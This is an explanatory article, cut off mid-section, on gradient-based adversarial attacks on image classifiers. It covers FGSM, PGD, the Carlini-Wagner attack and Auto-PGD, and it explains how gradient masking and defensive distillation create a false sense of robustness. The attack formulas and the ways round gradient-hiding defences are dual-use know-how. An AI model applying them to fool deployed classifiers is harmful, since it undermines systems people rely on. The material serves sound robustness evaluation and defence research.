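# Gradient obfuscation and gradient-based attacks on neural networks

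## What does it mean to attack a network through its gradients, and to hide them?

A gradient-based attack is a method of finding a small change to a neural network's input that makes the network give a wrong answer. The attacker calculates how the network's error would respond to a slight change in each part of the input (for a picture, each pixel), then shifts every part a little in the direction that increases the error. Researchers have known since about 2013 that these attacks easily fool image classifiers, which mislabel the altered picture even though it looks the same to a person. Many proposed defences work by disrupting this calculation, but a defence can do that and leave the network just as easy to fool. Much of the research on the subject has tried to determine which defences did so.

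### A classifier and its loss

An image classifier is a function whose input x is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels (the format of CIFAR-10, a standard test collection) is a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier passes these numbers through layers to produce its output. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the weights, which are collectively written as θ.

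The last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the *logits*. They can be any numbers at all, so the network converts them into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A network with three classes might output logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox" on some picture. Softmax takes their exponentials, which are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their sum to get probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

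The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong this output is, given the correct label. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. If the picture shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41. If it shows a fox, the loss is about 2.41.

### One backward pass, two gradients

Training a network requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which measures how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. There may be millions of weights, and backpropagation finds all the derivatives in one sweep using the chain rule. This rule says that if a affects b and b affects the loss, then the effect of a on the loss is the effect of a on b times the effect of b on the loss. The software runs the network forwards and stores every intermediate value, then works back from the loss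 towards the input, multiplying by each layer's derivatives in turn.

The first step back computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit. With softmax and cross-entropy, this is the probability the network assigns to that class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. For the cat picture, that gives −0.335 for "cat", +0.245 for "dog" and +0.090 for "fox".

Now suppose that the network has only one layer, and that a pixel of brightness 0.5 feeds the "cat" logit (and no other) through a weight of 3. The pixel contributes 3 × 0.5 to the logit. If the weight changes, the contribution changes by 0.5 per unit, and if the pixel changes, it changes by 3 per unit. So the chain rule gives

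- for the weight: −0.335 × 0.5 ≈ −0.17
- for the pixel: −0.335 × 3 ≈ −1.0

Training a network and attacking it share nearly all of their arithmetic. Someone training the network uses the weight's gradient, −0.17, and raises the weight a little to lower the loss, while an attacker uses the pixel's gradient, −1.0, and darkens the pixel to raise the loss.

The same holds for deep networks. At each layer, the software multiplies the derivative passed back to it by the layer's inputs to get the gradient for the layer's weights, and by those weights to get the derivative for the layer before. Training needs the second product anyway, because earlier layers would otherwise get no gradient. An attacker computes that product at the first layer too, which gives the derivatives with respect to the pixels. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, writes the gradient with respect to the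 weights as ∇θL and the gradient with respect to the input as ∇ₓL, and follows the field's custom of calling the latter simply the "gradient".

### The terms of an attack

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an *adversarial example* as an altered image that is close to the original under a stated measure of distance and that the network misclassifies.

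"Close" needs a number, and this is the *perturbation budget*, ε. The most common measure looks only at the largest change to any single pixel value, and a common budget under it is 8/255. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets every value move up or down by at most 8 steps. A value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. (Papers write the same budget in different ways. Athalye and colleagues put it as 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1, while Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put it as plain 8.)

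An attacker limited to changing each number in a small picture by eight steps out of 255 can still change all 3,072 numbers at once. Each number has up to 17 permitted values, so there are as many as 17 to the power 3,072 permitted pictures, far too many to try (the count has about 3,800 digits). A single backward pass gives a direction for every one of the 3,072 numbers, so losing the gradient is a serious setback for the attacker.

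The budget is meant to limit changes to those a person would not notice, but it does not do this very well. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel makes no visible difference but produces a large pixel-by-pixel distance, whereas noise within the budget can be visible on a smooth surface. Researchers keep the measure mostly because it is simple and lets them compare results.

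The same textbook divides the *threat model*, the stated assumptions about the attacker, into the attacker's goal, the changes the attacker may make, and what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the architecture and the weights. Athalye and colleagues also give the attacker full knowledge of the defence, except that if the defence makes random choices at test time, the attacker knows their probabilities but not their outcomes. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker sees only the network's inputs and outputs.

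Testing a defence against white-box attacks is useful even if such attacks are unrealistic. Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that white-box attacks on digital images are much of a danger in practice, because an attacker with that much access to a system might as well change the prediction directly. They may be right, but a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a defence that really holds against white-box attacks also holds against black-box ones. And hiding gradients can directly affect only an attacker who would otherwise have had them.

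*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. It always depends on the attack, because an attack can fail either when no adversarial example exists within the budget or when one exists and the attack misses it, and both cases count as successes for the defence. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, makes the point in terms of distance. An attack that finds a change that fools the network proves that the smallest such change is no larger than the one it found, but a security guarantee requires proof that the smallest change is no smaller than a given size.

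### A flat stretch with a cliff beside it

A one-dimensional example shows how an attack can miss. An attacker can alter a picture along only one direction, by an amount t of up to 8 brightness steps either way. The network sorts pictures into two classes, so it is wrong when the probability it gives the correct class falls below one half, which happens when the loss rises above 0.69.

Suppose a defended network's loss is 0.05 at the original picture (95% on the correct class) and stays at exactly 0.05 until t = 2. The loss then rises to 3 by t = 4 and stays there. The attacker computes the slope at t = 0 and gets zero. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the attack leaves the picture unchanged and reports failure. But there is an adversarial example at t = 4, using half the budget, where the network puts only 5% on the correct class.

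The loss of a truly robust network might rise from the start, to 0.1 and then 0.3, and still be under 0.69 when the budget runs out at 8 steps. The robust network can therefore have the larger gradient of the two. The slope at the input can help locate a misclassified input, but doesn't by itself measure how far away one is. In Gomes's two-dimensional version of this contrast, real robustness moves the boundary between classes away from the picture, while in the deceptive case the boundary stays close and only the gradient's direction changes.

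*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) already shows a similar curve, flat around the training points. It concludes that if a defence makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not fix the model's wrong predictions, an attacker can still reach those predictions by another route.

Goodfellow gives a construction that anyone can add to a network. Take an ordinary undefended classifier g and put a staircase function in front of it, so that the whole is f(x) = g(h(x)) with

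h(x) = ceil(255x) / 255

where "ceil" means rounding up to the next whole number. The staircase is level everywhere except at the edges of its steps, so the gradient of f is zero at almost every point. Meanwhile the function changes next to nothing. Any brightness that comes from an ordinary image file is already a multiple of 1/255, and h returns it as it was. It follows that every adversarial example against g that somebody can save as an ordinary image file is also an adversarial example against f. Goodfellow built the staircase to defeat CLEVER, a method that estimates robustness by sampling gradients near an input. CLEVER would sample nothing but zeros and rate f as highly robust.

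Uesato and colleagues give the gap a name and a definition. Let L(θ) be the true adversarial risk, which is the average, over the data, of the highest loss anywhere within the budget. Computing that highest loss exactly is intractable, so evaluators settle for L̂(θ, f), the average loss at the points that some particular attack f came up with. The difference is the network's *obscurity* to that attack:

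Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

The second term can never exceed the first, so a network can score well either because it has few adversarial examples or because it has many that f does not find. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Uesato and colleagues tested a denoising defence with a budget of only 2 steps. It kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack used in its original evaluation and 0% under theirs. In their terms, all of the apparent protection was obscurity. Mucsányi and colleagues state the resulting standard that a network is safe only if the permitted space contains no adversarial input, and a gradient method's failure to find one does not establish that.

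### Masked and obfuscated gradients

*Gradient masking* occurs when a network's gradients are of little use for finding adversarial examples, even though such examples exist. Athalye and colleagues take the term from Papernot and colleagues, and use *obfuscated gradients* for the special case in which a defence's design makes masking unavoidable. They distinguish this case from networks whose gradients become misleading through training, without any identifiable component causing this.

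A flat loss is only one way for this to happen. Goodfellow also lists gradients that point in the wrong direction, gradients that are too noisy, and a badly conditioned Hessian, which means that the loss curves far more sharply in some directions than in others, so a step length that suits one direction is wrong for another.

Papers differ in how they use the terms "masking" and "obfuscation". *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) keeps the distinction between the general condition and the designed case. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, treats the two as one strategy, in which a defender hides gradients deliberately. That excludes gradients hidden by accident. For example, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers used in voting, reports gradients of zero in two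 kinds of trained network and traces them to limited floating-point precision.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* also defines masking as a case of the attack estimating the gradient incorrectly, which seems too narrow. The slope of Goodfellow's staircase really is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who computes zero has made no mistake, and is stuck all the same. A better definition appears in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024): a defence masks its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. That covers the staircase, the flat stretch and the gradient that points the wrong way. (The phrase "gradient obfuscation" also has a separate meaning in federated learning, where participants train a shared model and add noise to the gradients they send, or compress them, to protect their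 private data, a practice that Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022) examine in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*.)

Athalye and colleagues sort obfuscated gradients into three kinds. *Shattered gradients* are missing or incorrect because the defence includes an operation that has no usable derivative or is numerically unstable. *Stochastic gradients* vary between runs because the defence makes random choices at test time, so a single run gives a poor estimate of the average gradient. *Vanishing or exploding gradients* become extremely small or large, typically because the defence repeatedly feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next. The whole computation then acts as a very deep network, and the chain rule multiplies derivatives across all of its layers.

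## Why does the method that trains a network also fool it?

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, and that small changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in a weighted sum. When adversarial examples were first found, many researchers suspected instead that deep networks were too nonlinear, and that training had fitted a highly irregular function with small pockets of wrong answers.

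### Many small changes add up

A single unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, giving w·x. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the picture, the sum becomes w·x + w·δ. When each pixel can change by at most ε, the attacker gets the largest increase by adding ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every pixel with a negative weight. Each pixel then adds ε times the size of its weight, so with n pixels and an average weight size of m, the sum grows by εmn. Because ε limits each pixel separately, the total can still grow with the number of pixels.

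Suppose the unit reads a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and the usual budget of 8/255. Each pixel shifts the sum by only about 0.0003, but the total shift is

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift then grows with the square root of n. If every weight has size 0.01, it is

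√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

which is about 55 times smaller. In the three-class example from the previous section, the logits were 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". A shift of 0.96 would take the "cat" logit down to 1.04, almost level with "dog", while random noise of the same strength would typically leave it between 1.98 and 2.02. The gap widens with the size of the picture. For a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 518.

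This explains why a network can cope well with noise and still be easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried noise as a remedy, training networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, while moving each pixel randomly up or down by the full budget. A simple gradient attack still fooled a network trained this way on 86.2% of the digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. A random perturbation is almost never aligned with the weights, so the training data had rarely included the kind of input that the attack produces.

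### Designing for training

Designers chose this linearity because it makes networks easier to train. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives layer by layer, so a signal that shrinks a little at each layer can be too small to be useful by the time it reaches the first one. Older networks often used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than 0.25. Ten sigmoid layers multiply the signal by at most 0.25 to the tenth power, about one millionth, before accounting for the weights. The ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, has a slope of 1 for positive inputs, so it doesn't shrink the signal there.

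Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers chose the ReLU, the maxout unit (which outputs the largest of several weighted sums) and the LSTM (a unit for processing sequences) for their nearly linear behaviour, which makes networks easier to train. People who train sigmoid networks carefully tune them to stay on the steep, nearly straight part of the curve for the same reason. The paper concludes that "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." Nearly linear behaviour keeps the gradient strong on its way back to the first layer, which also helps an attacker, who takes the gradient one step further to the pixels.

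They also tested a network of radial basis function (RBF) units, which respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern and stay near zero everywhere else. The attack still caused errors on 55.4% of digits, too many to call the network robust, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. A maxout network made errors on 89.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When the researchers tried to build deeper networks from units like these RBF units, every version nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error even on the training data.

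There seems to be a trade-off between ease of training and resistance to attack, though Goodfellow and colleagues don't claim it is permanent. They suggest that better optimisation methods might make it possible to train more nonlinear networks. They also note that a network with a hidden layer can in principle represent a function that stays constant around each training picture. Ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn such a function, unlike adversarial training, which is covered later.

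### How straight is the path?

The argument holds only if the network is roughly linear over the distance an attack covers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, checked this by moving in a straight line from an image to an adversarial example and recording the logit of the class the attacker wanted. Over the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, the logit changed almost in proportion to the distance, with a correlation above 0.9.

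*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) claims that its findings falsify the linear explanation. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions, and its slope changes only at the borders, where some unit switches on or off. The paper finds that an image and its adversarial example lie in different regions, and that the attack's direction crosses significantly more borders than a random direction.

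That seems too strong. The result rules out a strict version of the explanation, in which the picture and its adversarial example share one linear region. But the number of borders is a poor measure of curvature, because the slope may change very little at each one. A gentle arc drawn with a thousand short segments is no more bent than the same arc drawn with ten. On the other hand, a correlation above 0.9 is a fairly weak test of straightness (the parabola t² has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line between 0 and 1). The attacker needs the slope at the start to remain a fair guide for the length of a step, and both findings are compatible with that.

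### Theorems about random networks

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, turned a version of the linearity argument into a proof. Their network has d inputs and k hidden units, and it sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aₗ ψ(wₗ·x)

Here ψ is the activation function, the weights wₗ are random draws from a bell curve, and each aₗ is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The input x has length √d, so a typical entry has size about 1.

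With high probability, the output f(x) has a size of about 1 regardless of the number of inputs, d, and the gradient also has a length of about 1. The gradient stays nearly the same as long as the attacker moves a distance much smaller than √d, so the function is close to linear over that distance. With a slope of 1, a step of length about 0.8 therefore brings an output of 0.8 to zero. For 3,072 inputs, the length of x is about 55, so the step is under 2% of it. As the number of inputs grows, the required change becomes a smaller fraction of the input.

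For ReLU units, the proof requires the width k to be somewhat larger than d but smaller than an exponential function of a power of d. For smooth activations, it requires the same kind of upper limit, but the minimum width doesn't depend on d. Daniely and Schacham had already proved a similar result for ReLU networks much narrower than d, using several gradient steps. This leaves a small gap for ReLU networks with widths close to d, and the exponentially wide case is also open. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to a broader set of activation functions.

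Bubeck and colleagues also ran experiments on random networks with up to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, a step along the gradient changed the class of every input they tried. The deeper networks behaved the same way once d and k were large enough, but the necessary size appeared to grow with depth. These networks were all untrained. Training starts from a random network and might in principle remove the weakness.

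### Theorems about trained networks

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained to separate two classes. They proved that in some settings gradient training ends at a fragile network even though a robust one exists that fits the same data.

The proof depends on what training does after the network has classified every training example correctly. The loss can still fall if the outputs grow, so the weights keep growing. Earlier theorems had shown that the direction of the weights approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for *margin maximisation*, the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. For a linear classifier, maximising the margin also maximises the distance from each example to the boundary,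 so one might expect it to produce robust networks in general.

Their illustration shows why it may not. It uses d training examples, all at right angles to one another and of length √d, with half in each class. Each hidden unit matches one example and pushes the network's output toward that example's class.

- In the robust network, each unit has a bias of −1, which holds it well below zero for every example but its own. No change shorter than √d/2 can flip an answer.
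- In the fragile network, the weights are half as large and the biases are zero. It gives the same outputs on the training data with smaller parameters, so it does better at margin maximisation. But every unit now sits exactly on the edge of switching on.

The attacker can fool the fragile network by adding a little of every example from the opposite class to the input. With d = 3,072, each of the 1,536 opposing units rises from 0 to only about 0.0013, but together they subtract 2 from the output, which falls from +1 to −1. The change has length 2√2, or about 2.8, compared with 55 for the input. Fooling the robust network would take a change of length at least 27.7. As in Goodfellow's explanation, many tiny effects add up, but here they come from hidden units rather than pixels.

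The general theorem covers any number of hidden units and any starting weights, provided that training reaches zero loss. But the training examples must be few, all have the same length, and be nearly at right angles to one another. Even if they are exactly at right angles, the theorem allows only 1,024 examples for a network with 3,072 inputs. An extension allows larger datasets if the examples with the smallest margin meet these conditions.

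In experiments on random points with random labels, Vardi and colleagues used up to d^1.5 examples, well past the limit. A single small perturbation still flipped the classification of all the examples on or near the margin, which made up at least 92% of the training set. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

Neither theorem covers large image classifiers, which have many more layers than the networks in the proofs. Real pictures also form clusters of similar images, which the theorem of Vardi and colleagues excludes except in an extension. Their result applies to the training examples, not new pictures, and describes where training would end if it ran forever with infinitely small steps. The perturbation that fools the network is a sum of training examples, and the proof doesn't establish whether an attacker following the input gradient would find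 it. For large trained networks, the evidence that gradients lead to adversarial examples comes from running the attacks.

### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the linearity argument directly to a whole network. The attacker treats the loss as if it were linear around the picture, with the input gradient playing the part of the weights. The best perturbation within the budget is then

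x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It requires one forward and one backward pass. The sign function discards the size of each derivative, so a pixel with a derivative of 0.001 moves as far as a pixel with a derivative of 1. This is the right choice when the limit is on the largest change to any pixel, because changing one pixel less doesn't allow the attacker to change another more.

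For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. With a budget of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, FGSM raised the error rate to 99%. The budget is large, but MNIST digits are essentially black and white, and people can still read them after the change.

For deep networks the formula is only an approximation, but the attack still worked well. It produced the maxout network's 89.4% error rate. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered pictures and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. These were ordinary undefended networks, and one step was enough for most pictures. The method is less reliable on a network whose slope changes quickly, because it makes the whole allowed change in a direction computed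 at a single point.

### Many steps: PGD

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) )

where α is the step size and P is the *projection*, which returns the picture to the nearest permitted one. (The attacker is climbing the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer that has stuck.) Under a per-pixel budget, the projection simply clips each value. Take a pixel with a value of 120, a budget of 8 and a step size of 3. If its derivative stays positive, it goes to 123, then 126, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. If the derivative changes sign when the pixel is at 126, the next step takes it back to 123. FGSM couldn't have made that correction.

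Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call PGD the most popular white-box attack and trace it to work by Kurakin and colleagues and by Madry and colleagues. The standard version uses a fixed step size. The attack may start at the original picture or at a random point within the budget, and an evaluator can run it several times from different random points. Together these *restarts* form one attack, so a picture counts towards robust accuracy only if every run fails.

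Restarts help when the loss is flat at the starting point, as in the previous section's one-dimensional example, where it was flat until t = 2. Suppose it is also flat for all negative t. A random start within the budget of 8 steps either way lands beyond t = 2 with probability 6/16, and from there the attack has either already succeeded or has a slope to follow. Five random starts would therefore find an adversarial example about 90% of the time. In 3,072 dimensions, a handful of random starts covers far less of the space, so restarts help much less than they do in this example.

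### The Carlini and Wagner attack

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss. Carlini and Wagner turned this around and looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer t. In its Euclidean version (where distance is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes), their attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared size of the change. The second measures how far the network is from giving the wrong answer, and the constant c sets the balance between them. After comparing seven candidates for f, they settled on one based on the logits Z:

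f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

For the cat picture with logits 2, 1 and 0 and the target "dog", f starts at 2 − 1 = 1 and falls as the "dog" logit catches up with the "cat" logit. With κ = 0, f stays at zero once "dog" is ahead. Only the distance term then matters, so the attack starts to shrink the change. A larger κ makes the attack continue until "dog" leads by that amount, which produces a more confident mistake.

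The attack uses binary search to find the smallest value of c that works. If c is too small, the optimiser keeps the change to the input small but never changes the network's answer. In the MNIST tests, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but it made larger changes than necessary because its early steps followed the direction in which f fell fastest.

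The choice of f had a large effect. With random target classes on MNIST, the logit version found an adversarial example every time. A nearly identical version that used softmax probabilities instead succeeded only 44% of the time, because a confident network's probabilities barely respond to small changes. An attacker who used the softmax version would have seen more than half of the attacks fail, even though the network had no defence.

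An attack must also keep each pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step, as PGD does, can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps, because the momentum doesn't account for the clipping. The attacker can instead put the clipping inside the function that the attack minimises, but this code can itself flatten the gradient. If the optimiser pushes a pixel to 1.3, the network receives 1.0, just as it would at 1.29 or 1.31. The derivative for that pixel is therefore zero, so the attack can't detect that a darker pixel would be better.

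Carlini and Wagner avoided this with a change of variable. In place of the pixel itself, the attack adjusts an unrestricted number w for each pixel and sets

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a brightness of 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88, and a w of 2 gives 0.98. The slope gets small near the ends but never reaches zero, so gradient descent can always move a pixel back from either end.

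With the best objective and random targets, the average size of the change on MNIST was 3.47 with the tanh method, 3.41 with clipping after each step, and 4.11 with clipping inside the function. All three methods always found an adversarial example, so in this test the flat spots from clipping inside the function made the changes about a fifth larger but didn't stop the attack. The tanh method has the advantage of working with any optimiser. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, which adapts its step sizes, because it found equally good solutions much faster than the alternatives. They also ran the attack from several random starting points near the original picture, since any method that follows a slope can get stuck on the nearest good solution.

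### The step size

PGD has no tanh or binary search to set up, but a poorly chosen step size can make a network look robust. Suppose the loss in the one-dimensional example now has a small, harmless peak at t = 1, dips, and then climbs to a misclassification beyond t = 3. With a step size of 0.8, the attack goes to 0.8, then to 1.6, where the slope points back, and it alternates between those two points however many iterations it runs. A step size of 16, twice the budget, jumps over the small peak, but every step lands on an edge of the permitted range, at t = −8 or t = 8, so the attack would miss an adversarial example that lay only between 3 and 5.

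Croce and Hein measured the effect on published networks by running PGD for 100 iterations with five restarts and changing only the step size. The table shows the resulting robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for defences by Mustafa and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, and Pang and colleagues, and for a network that Madry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples. The attack used a loss built from differences between logits for Wang and Zhang's network and cross-entropy for the others. The last column shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein put together in the same paper.

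| Defence | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 0.28% |
| Wang and Zhang | 61.40% | 53.79% | 38.23% | 29.35% |
| Pang and colleagues | 7.27% | 5.96% | 17.23% | 1.02% |
| Madry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.04% |

Wang and Zhang had reported 58.6% for their network. An evaluator using the smallest step would have found 61.40% and taken it as confirmation, although a larger step alone would have lowered the figure by 23 percentage points. Larger steps are not always better, since the largest step made the attack much weaker on the network of Pang and colleagues. Step size made little difference for the network of Madry and colleagues, and the full set of attacks lowered its best PGD result by less than one point.

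Croce and Hein's solution is Auto-PGD, which starts with a large step and reduces it when progress stalls. The first step size is 2ε, or 16 brightness steps under the usual budget. The attack reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints, which come closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 iterations, they fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

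- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss; or
- the attack did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found and continues from there. If it halves at each of the first four checkpoints, the step size falls from 16 to 1. The early steps range across the whole permitted region, and the later ones search close to the best point. Each update also keeps a quarter of the previous movement as momentum, which steadies the large early steps. The evaluator has to choose only the number of iterations.

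With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy to 4.48% on the network of Mustafa and colleagues and 3.53% on that of Pang and colleagues. It came close to the best of the three fixed step sizes on one network and beat all three on the other. Across 43 models, it did better than the best of six fixed-step versions on 32. The average improvement was small, with robust accuracy at 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that did best overall. Most of the networks weren't very sensitive to the step size, so Auto-PGD mainly helps by avoiding a bad choice on those that were.

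Auto-PGD underperformed mainly on networks where a fixed step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss so much that following it closely is a mistake, and that such large steps succeed because they act as a random search partly guided by the gradient.

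## What happens when outputs or activations saturate?

A function *saturates* when pushing its input further in one direction barely changes its output. Softmax saturates whenever a network is very confident. Every attack that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss must backpropagate through softmax, so high confidence can obscure a network's gradients even without a deliberate defence.

### How confidence shrinks the gradient

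Call the correct class k. In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −zₖ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the second term is the average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities, so

∇ₓL = −∇ₓzₖ + Σᵢ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

Because the probabilities add up to 1, this is the same as

∇ₓL = Σᵢ pᵢ ∇ₓ(zᵢ − zₖ)

Each term is the direction in which one wrong class gains on the correct class, weighted by the probability the network assigns to that wrong class. (The term for class k is zero.) As pₖ approaches 1, all the other probabilities approach 0, so the gradient shrinks even if the directions are no less useful.

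Suppose there are two classes and the correct class's logit is 5 higher than the other's. The wrong class then has a softmax probability of about 0.0067. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 100 makes every logit 100 times larger but keeps their order, so the network classifies every input as before and has exactly the same adversarial examples. The difference between the logits is now 500, and the wrong class's probability is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual format for neural networks, is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero (this is *underflow*). The gradient of the loss is then also zero, and the attack cannot use it to choose a direction. An attacker can restore the probability of 0.0067 by dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax.

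According to *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), e^(−λ) becomes zero when λ reaches 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.3 in 32-bit and 744.4 in 64-bit. So e⁻⁵⁰⁰ is still nonzero in 64-bit arithmetic, but an attacker working in 16-bit would lose the gradient at a lead of only about 17.

Rounding distorts the gradient before underflow does. When the correct class's logit leads by 20, the wrong class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic can store. But the correct class's probability is so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1. Software that computes the correct class's part of the gradient as pₖ − 1 then gets zero, so the attack still raises the wrong class's logit but no longer lowers the correct one's.

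A small but nonzero gradient doesn't affect FGSM or PGD, which use only its sign, but it does hinder attacks that balance the loss against the size of the change. On an undefended network, Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of one softmax-based objective averaged 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. If the constant c, which weights the loss, was large enough for the attack to make progress at the start, it was about a million times too large by the end.

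### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence of this kind uses distillation. It multiplies the logits much as in the example above, although its designers did not intend this. Distillation began as a way to compress a large network. The large network, or teacher, labels the training pictures with its own probabilities, and a smaller network learns from these *soft labels*. A soft label might give a handwritten digit an 80% chance of being a 7 and a 20% chance of being a 1.

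Papernot and colleagues adapted this into a defence, *defensive distillation*, in which both networks are the same size. It uses a softmax with a *temperature* T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defence has four steps:

1. Train the teacher with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training pictures, at the same temperature, to get soft labels.
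3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at that temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Soft labels were meant to make the network overfit less, and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie.

The change of temperature in the last step mattered more. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so a network that needs one logit to lead by 5 after this division has to learn a lead of 500. At test time the logits are no longer divided by 100, so the lead stays at 500. Carlini and Wagner checked this by summing the absolute values of all ten logits, which averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at a temperature of 100. In most cases the probabilities of the wrong classes rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and so did the gradient.

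Defensive distillation looked excellent in early tests. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) report in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that, in the original evaluation on MNIST, it cut an attack's success rate from 97% to 0.45%. (Carlini and Wagner give the starting figure as 95%.) That attack uses gradients to choose a few pixels at a time and sets them fully on or off. Papernot and McDaniel then tried FGSM with a budget of 0.3, which fooled an ordinary network on 88.03% of the digits and a network distilled at a temperature of 100 on fewer than 1.5%.

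### Two ways to break it

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, examined why the pixel-by-pixel attack had failed against distilled networks. The attack had two versions, and Papernot and colleagues used the one that took gradients through the softmax, where the gradients vanished.

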